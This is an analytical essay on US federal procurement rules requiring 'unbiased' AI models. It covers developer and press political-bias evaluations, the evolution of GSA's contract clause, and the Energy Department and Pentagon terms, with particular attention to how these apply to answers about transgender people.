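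This method treats neutrality as helping both sides equally well, which is close to the tolerant, open-minded neutrality that Alan Rozenshtein defended. A model that took its definition of sex from Executive Order 14168 and refused to argue against it would score badly. So a developer that purged "transgenderism" from its model would do worse on the only bias test the memo describes.

Paired prompts are less useful when the user's question is neutral. A model might write equally good essays for and against the claim that a trans woman is a woman, but always give the same yes or no answer when someone simply asks whether she is.

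### What the developers measured

OpenAI and Anthropic published political-bias tests in the autumn of 2025, after the order and before the memo. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The order can't fully explain these tests, because Anthropic had already been reporting on political bias for each new model since February 2025.

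Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, covering tasks from formal essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies of six models, including its own. The main measure was whether a model engaged with both prompts in a pair in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

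Having a Claude model grade Claude is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time on even-handedness. Human graders had agreed only 85% of the time on a similar task. The two AI graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. That could matter for questions about gender, which a model might politely avoid answering.

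The comparison between companies is less reliable. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without, and it acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results. It tested Claude with the prompt from its consumer app, but customers who build on the model directly can configure it differently, so an agency might buy a version that behaves differently from the one with the published score.

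Anthropic's later models scored slightly higher. The company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 it reported 99% for its three 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find out how many pairs Anthropic used or what graded them. The site ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed on 34 to 36.

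A model can have a high average score and still do badly on gender topics. Anthropic's 2025 test averaged nine prompt pairs per topic and weighted every pair equally. A model that failed all nine pairs on transgender rights and passed everything else would have scored 99.3%. Anthropic's 2025 post doesn't name any gender topic, but the company released the prompts, so an agency could check results by topic or add its own pairs.

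OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a different design, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the replies from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
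- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. The topics include "gender roles" and parenting, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention transgender people.

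OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. About 5.75% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues, according to the company's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). A federal chatbot that answers questions about passports or health benefits could get a very different mix of questions.

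Some conservatives don't trust these self-assessments. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group, objected that OpenAI had measured only the factors it chose itself. The group cited an American Enterprise Institute finding that ChatGPT favoured left-leaning think tanks over right-leaning ones.

### The Washington Post's test and the problem of intent

In mid-2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan notice, described the analysis as new on 2 July. That date is consistent with the models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Opus 4.8 was still Anthropic's next-best model when the company launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports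 a slight further gain in even-handedness.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab promotes as a conservative chatbot, also leaned left. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

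These numbers look much worse than the developers' own, but the Post measured something different. It asked each question once, without pairing it with a mirror-image question, and checked which side's arguments appeared in the reply. It also limited replies to 30 words, leaving little room for a second side. Without that limit, GPT-5.5 gives one-sided answers much less often. The Decoder adds that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus. On those questions the order's two principles are in tension, because a more balanced answer may be less truthful.

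Grok leaned left more often than right overall, but on trans rights it gave only right-leaning arguments. The Decoder points out that the answer matches Elon Musk's public position and suggests that someone deliberately intervened. That is plausible, especially since an earlier version of Grok said in 2024 that no one should misgender Caitlyn Jenner for any reason. If xAI did steer the answer without disclosing it, the company would have done what the order forbids, though in the opposite direction from the order's examples. But one short answer can't establish that it did, because new training data could have had the same effect without anyone at xAI intending it.

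All of these tests are limited because they examine only a model's replies, while the order forbids developers to encode ideological judgments "intentionally". A model can pick up an unplanned slant from the text it learns from or from the people who rate its answers during training. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) describes research from Stanford and Dartmouth in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions, on topics that included transgender rights. They saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. xAI presumably did not intend this, given how Musk promotes Grok.

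To show that a slant is intentional, an agency would need a system prompt, training instructions or internal messages. Anthropic publishes some of the traits it trains Claude to have, including respect for "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". This is a deliberate choice about how to handle politics, and publishing it probably brings it within the order's exception for judgments accessible to users. The memo makes both evidence of intent and the results of bias tests optional, so an agency that requests only the minimum may not learn whether a model has a slant, let alone whether it is deliberate.

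### Should vendors evaluate themselves?

Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports the memo's aims but thinks it trusts vendors too much. Companies can tune their models to do well on popular tests, and they benefit from the results they report. Hickok points out that OMB's general guidance on buying AI, from April 2025, requires independent evaluation, while the new memo doesn't mention it. More than 20 procurement professionals Hickok interviewed agreed that evaluations should be independent.

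Hickok's other main criticism concerns existing contracts, which most of the big developers already had when the memo came out. xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI's $1 contract ran until August 2026. Hickok calls the phrase "to the extent practicable" a "massive loophole" and wants agencies to review every contract now and suspend vendors that don't comply. Hickok's example is Grok's output about "white genocide" in South Africa and its Holocaust denial talking points, not anything about gender. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok saw no sign of them as of March 2026.

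Hickok also objects that complaints go to the vendor, which then decides what to do about them. This is only partly fair, because the memo requires agencies to have a reporting process too. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the complaints, so outsiders can't tell whether a problem is common.

One argument for a light rule is that more paperwork slows purchases. Hickok acknowledges this but thinks it should not outweigh people's rights and safety. A better argument, at least on gender, is that a federal test of neutrality would need an official view of what a balanced answer about trans people looks like. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. Requiring disclosure avoids the need for an official view, and it is also the part of the scheme easiest to defend under the First Amendment.

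Independent testing could keep that advantage. An outside body could run published pairs of prompts on the version an agency actually uses, report the scores by topic, and let the agency decide how to respond. This would meet Hickok's objection to self-evaluation without requiring an official answer on gender. Even if the memo doesn't change, the gap in existing contracts may narrow if agencies follow its advice to add the terms, where practicable, before extending a contract. For example, xAI's deal runs until March 2027.

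## Contract terms and enforcement in 2026

The OMB memo told agencies to write the Unbiased AI Principles into their contracts but left the exact terms to them. The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote terms that could reach many vendors, because agencies across the government buy software through its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of contracts with pre-negotiated terms and prices. GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March and a revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June. It issued the final text at the end of September. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules that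 applies before formal rulemaking.

Over these months GSA removed the reference to DEI and then most of the language on neutrality, but made it easier for the government to stop using a model.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality wording | No manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Same ban without DEI, plus a ban on embedding ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts | Both bans gone; the model should prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" |
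| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Develop and monitor the model in line with the principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Government tests | Automated tests at any time, with no duty to disclose methods | Automated tests, with disclosure only if the government relies on them to end a contract | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" |
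| Remedy | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; notice and a chance to cure before termination; capped decommissioning costs | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the affected task or delivery order |

### The March and June drafts

The March draft stayed close to the order's text. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma, three months after OMB left DEI out of its memo. But it omitted the order's exception for judgments that a user prompts or can readily discover. Under that wording, a developer could not have defended an instruction about pronouns by showing that it had published the instruction.

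The vendor's duty was only to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, and GSA did not define that phrase. An agency and a vendor could agree to change the paragraphs on data rights, privacy, portability and model updates for a particular purchase, but not the neutrality paragraph, which contained this duty.

Another provision in the draft might have mattered more for gender. It said an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Developers commonly restrict abusive content about groups of people, so an agency could have argued that a model had to write something demeaning about trans people if asked. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. That made the rule milder, though it is hard to see how else a vendor would remove a refusal learned in training.

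GSA had planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts in Refresh 31, a periodic update to their terms. It then put the clause off to Refresh 32, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), and extended the comment period to 3 April. In a notice to industry, GSA (2026) said it would consider relevant comments but not formally respond to them. The law firm Bradley (2026) told contractors that month that the debate was largely over and the clause had "survived", but GSA went back to the text and asked for comments again.

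The June draft covered LLMs that process government data, while the March draft had covered AI in general. It also dropped the mention of DEI, according to *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Venable. GSA kept the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" and listed ways a vendor might break it. A vendor could not "intentionally introduce or embed" ideological judgments by selecting training data, fine-tuning the model, writing system prompts, or choosing the reference documents a model looks up when it answers.

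The clause was more even-handed on paper because DEI was not its sole example, but its list of methods reached much further into how developers build their models. The clause also fitted poorly with the order, which treats disclosing a system prompt as one way to be transparent about ideological judgments. Under the clause, a vendor that published its instructions on pronouns would have given GSA evidence of a possible breach.

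GSA asked the public five questions about the June draft, covering scope, data protection and accountability, the roles of different companies, terms for subcontractors, and foreign control. None was about neutrality, though many of the objections concerned it.

### The objections

Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that more than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, submitted one of the most detailed comments on neutrality. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT argues that the ban on embedding judgments through training data would put "virtually all LLMs" in violation, because every developer has to choose what text to train on.

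The draft prohibited embedding ideological judgments, and choosing data for its quality or cost does not necessarily do that. But officials would have struggled to tell the difference on a subject like gender. Suppose a developer trains a model on medical associations' guidelines on gender care and filters out forums that abuse trans people. The developer could describe both choices as ordinary quality control, while an official who disliked the results could call them ideological.

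ACT makes a better point about companies that build on somebody else's model. Many small firms adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to a specialised field. They cannot audit the original developer's choices, so they cannot show that nobody introduced an ideological slant on purpose. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, similarly told GSA that contractors who merely operate a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

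ACT also objected to secret tests. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal its methods only when it relied on them to terminate a contract for an uncorrected breach of the principles. A vendor could therefore spend heavily on neutrality and learn only at termination that the agency understood neutrality differently. ACT conceded that secrecy has a purpose, since companies might otherwise build models just to pass the test. It proposed that the government give a general description of its benchmarks when it signs the contract and not change it afterwards.

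The draft already required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But it set no minimum time for the fix. ACT feared that a new administration, or an official annoyed by how a company had negotiated, could change the test and end the contract suddenly. It cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that this was a practical risk.

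Palantir, which sells data platforms that can run other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal. In its comment, it argued that GSA has no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule and that the clause was incompatible with normal commercial practice. Palantir also said it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. Civil liberties groups objected on other grounds. In a joint letter, EFF, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy and Technology named the Unbiased AI Principles as a key concern.

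GSA kept the clause but made concessions to both sides on neutrality in the final text. It also avoided part of Palantir's challenge for now by issuing the clause as a deviation from its own acquisition regulation, because an agency's power over its own contracts is easier to defend than a power to bind the whole government. The question may return with the formal rulemaking, for which GSA has not set a date. The agency credited "stakeholder feedback" in general terms and did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so specific deletions cannot be confidently traced to specific comments.

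### What the final clause keeps

Under the final clause, a vendor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. These requirements repeat most of the order's truth-seeking principle, but the clause shortens "historical accuracy", a phrase that recalled Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers, to "accuracy". It also drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments.

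"Reasonable efforts" is a standard for the vendor's conduct, so a single bad answer would not prove a breach if the vendor had tested the model sensibly and corrected the faults it found. This standard suits AI models because their answers vary from one try to the next, and it gives vendors a reason to keep records of their testing.

Vendors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the principles on request, although the clause no longer lists what those principles are, as Will (2026) noted in *'Hallelujah'*, a report on reactions to the text. A vendor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs or makes them less truthful.

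The government's powers have shrunk much less. It may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It may also suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with the performance issues. If an agency terminates for cause, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the affected task or delivery order, which is an individual purchase under a larger contract. The executive order set no limit on this liability.

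Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the Unbiased AI Principles with "Hallelujah". She acknowledged that GSA's options were limited while the order remains in force, and thought the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, was warier. She did not object to testing for bias, which she called a significant problem in some models, but she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She said it could be code for refusing to work with a company because officials had decided that certain content was ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology expected the "really scaled-back version" to do significantly less harm. He still saw "a little bit of room" for an official to compel a vendor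 to comply, since an administration with a political agenda could read the duty of accuracy and objectivity broadly.

McSherry's worry has more support than the word "reasonable" might suggest, because a vendor can meet every obligation in the clause and still have its model suspended after a test whose criteria the government chose. An official does not have to show that the vendor did anything wrong, though suspending the model also deprives the agency of a tool its staff use.

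### What this could mean for answers about gender

The neutrality provisions in GSA's clause have never mentioned gender or "transgenderism", so any application to gender is a matter of inference.

The word "unsolicited" may partly replace the order's exception for prompted judgments, which the clause omits. If an employee asks a chatbot to draft an email that calls a trans colleague "she", the employee has solicited the pronoun. If the employee asks for a summary of the leave policy and the model adds a paragraph urging staff to state their pronouns, the addition is unsolicited and could count as ideological in a test. By the same reading, so would an added paragraph saying that sex is fixed at conception. An official who took Executive Order 14168 as a statement of fact might see only the pronoun paragraph as ideology, and the clause has no definition that would rule this out.

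The accuracy duty matters more for medical questions. An employee at a health agency might ask what researchers know about the effects of puberty blockers, drugs that delay puberty, on adolescents with gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between one's sex and gender identity). If the reliable evidence is incomplete, a model that presents either benefit or harm as settled would not meet the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty. This sensible requirement also gives a vendor a better answer to an official who treats any information about transgender care as woke, as Samir Jain predicted in 2025. The vendor can point to the evidence and to its own reasonable efforts.

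The clause, like the order, is harder to apply when a user asks whether a trans woman is a woman. The answer is not unsolicited, and the duty of accuracy does not settle what it should be. The final clause no longer requires the vendor to be neutral on the question. An agency that disliked the model's usual answer would probably find it simpler to suspend the model than to prove a breach.

### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

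Under the order, every new federal contract for an LLM must still require compliance with both principles. GSA's final clause includes a version of the truth-seeking principle but no longer explicitly requires neutrality, so an agency that relied on it alone might not satisfy the order. Other departments have written their own terms.

The Energy Department issued its terms in Acquisition Letter 2026-05 on 8 May 2026, between GSA's two drafts. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, must insert a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. Vendors must pass the clause on to all their subcontractors. The letter exempts national security systems. For now it also excludes management and operating contracts, the kind under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories,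 because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

Its neutrality wording is far more demanding than GSA's. By default, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint. The vendor "will ensure" that default responses do not promote or disadvantage any viewpoint unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective. The clause does not mention DEI. It also mostly avoids the problem of proving intent, because a systematic slant in the answers violates it regardless of cause.

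Applied literally to gender, this would rule out a flat yes or no as the default answer to whether a trans woman is a woman, because either answer disadvantages a viewpoint. A model could report the definition of sex in Executive Order 14168 as current federal policy, but even adopting that definition as its own would be awkward. Describing the disagreement would be the safest default, though it would not help a model choose pronouns.

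The department also requires tests that OMB had left optional. Vendors must run and periodically update evaluations for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using paired prompts where feasible, and provide summary results on request. They must also check each year that the system still complies. The clause covers demographic bias even though it implements an order against DEI. The letter defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness" and refers to the government's obligation to serve all citizens "equitably". It does not list demographic groups, but a trans employee could reasonably argue that a chatbot that gave trans people worse help was biased under this definition.

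If a vendor materially fails to comply, the Energy Department can send a written notice and set a deadline for fixing the problem. If the vendor misses the deadline, the department may withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations, or terminate the contract. A poor evaluation can hurt a company's chances of winning later work. GSA can suspend a model more quickly, but the Energy Department's terms require more of vendors and allow heavier penalties.

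The Pentagon followed on 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect. John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, told acquisition leaders in a memo that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, Harper reported. The memo included three templates. One helps the office that needs the software choose which transparency requirements to apply, another lists the documents bidders are to submit, and the third provides contract wording.

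Tenaglia described the templates as a way to "document, solicit, and enforce these Unbiased AI Principles", so the Pentagon kept the term that GSA had mostly deleted three weeks earlier. Military departments and commands can tailor the language to the context and risk of each purchase. According to one attachment, a company further from the original developer will have less information to give. Vendors must comply, but much of what compliance requires can be adjusted, so a vendor could face different wording from two parts of the same department. A company selling one model to GSA, the Energy Department and the Army may find it easiest to build to the strictest of the three agencies' terms.

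### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, GSA's clause had been in force for less than seven weeks. At first it applied mainly to new contracts, though contracting officers can choose to add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts through Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). In April, Bradley said vendors would have 60 days to accept such a change or risk losing their contracts. Sixty days from 6 November is early January 2027, so even if GSA kept to its schedule, some vendors could still have been deciding in early December whether to sign.

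The final clause expressly covers chatbots, generative assistants and document tools in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. This addresses ACT's worry that ChatGPT might be exempt as a "common commercial product" while specialised models were not. The Energy Department's letter gives Microsoft's Word and Excel as examples of products that may be exempt.

GSA's purchasing decisions that autumn give little sign of a purge. On 27 October it announced an expanded agreement with Anthropic that gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude models (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI had signed a new agreement the month before, and Google was offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency until 15 November. GSA had deals with Google and Anthropic even though Gemini almost certainly supplied the order's example about misgendering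 and the Pentagon was still in court with Anthropic. The deals do not show that the companies' models passed any test of neutrality, since low prices and demand from agencies could explain them on their own.

Merve Hickok cited Grok's output about "white genocide" and its Holocaust denial talking points in calling for stricter enforcement. Under the new terms, this output would be an easier case than most disputes about gender, because Holocaust denial is false and an official could object to it as inaccurate without deciding what counts as ideology. If xAI's contract included GSA's final clause, the agency could suspend Grok immediately without having to prove that anyone at xAI intended the answers. To terminate for cause, it would presumably have to show that xAI's efforts to prevent them had been unreasonable.

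The financial threat depends on how agencies pay. If the clause covered a $0.47 purchase of Gemini, a 25% cap would limit Google's liability for decommissioning to about 12 cents, however much the agency spent removing the model. Wilkinson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have moved to charging federal customers by usage. An agency that placed a $2 million order on those terms could recover up to $500,000.
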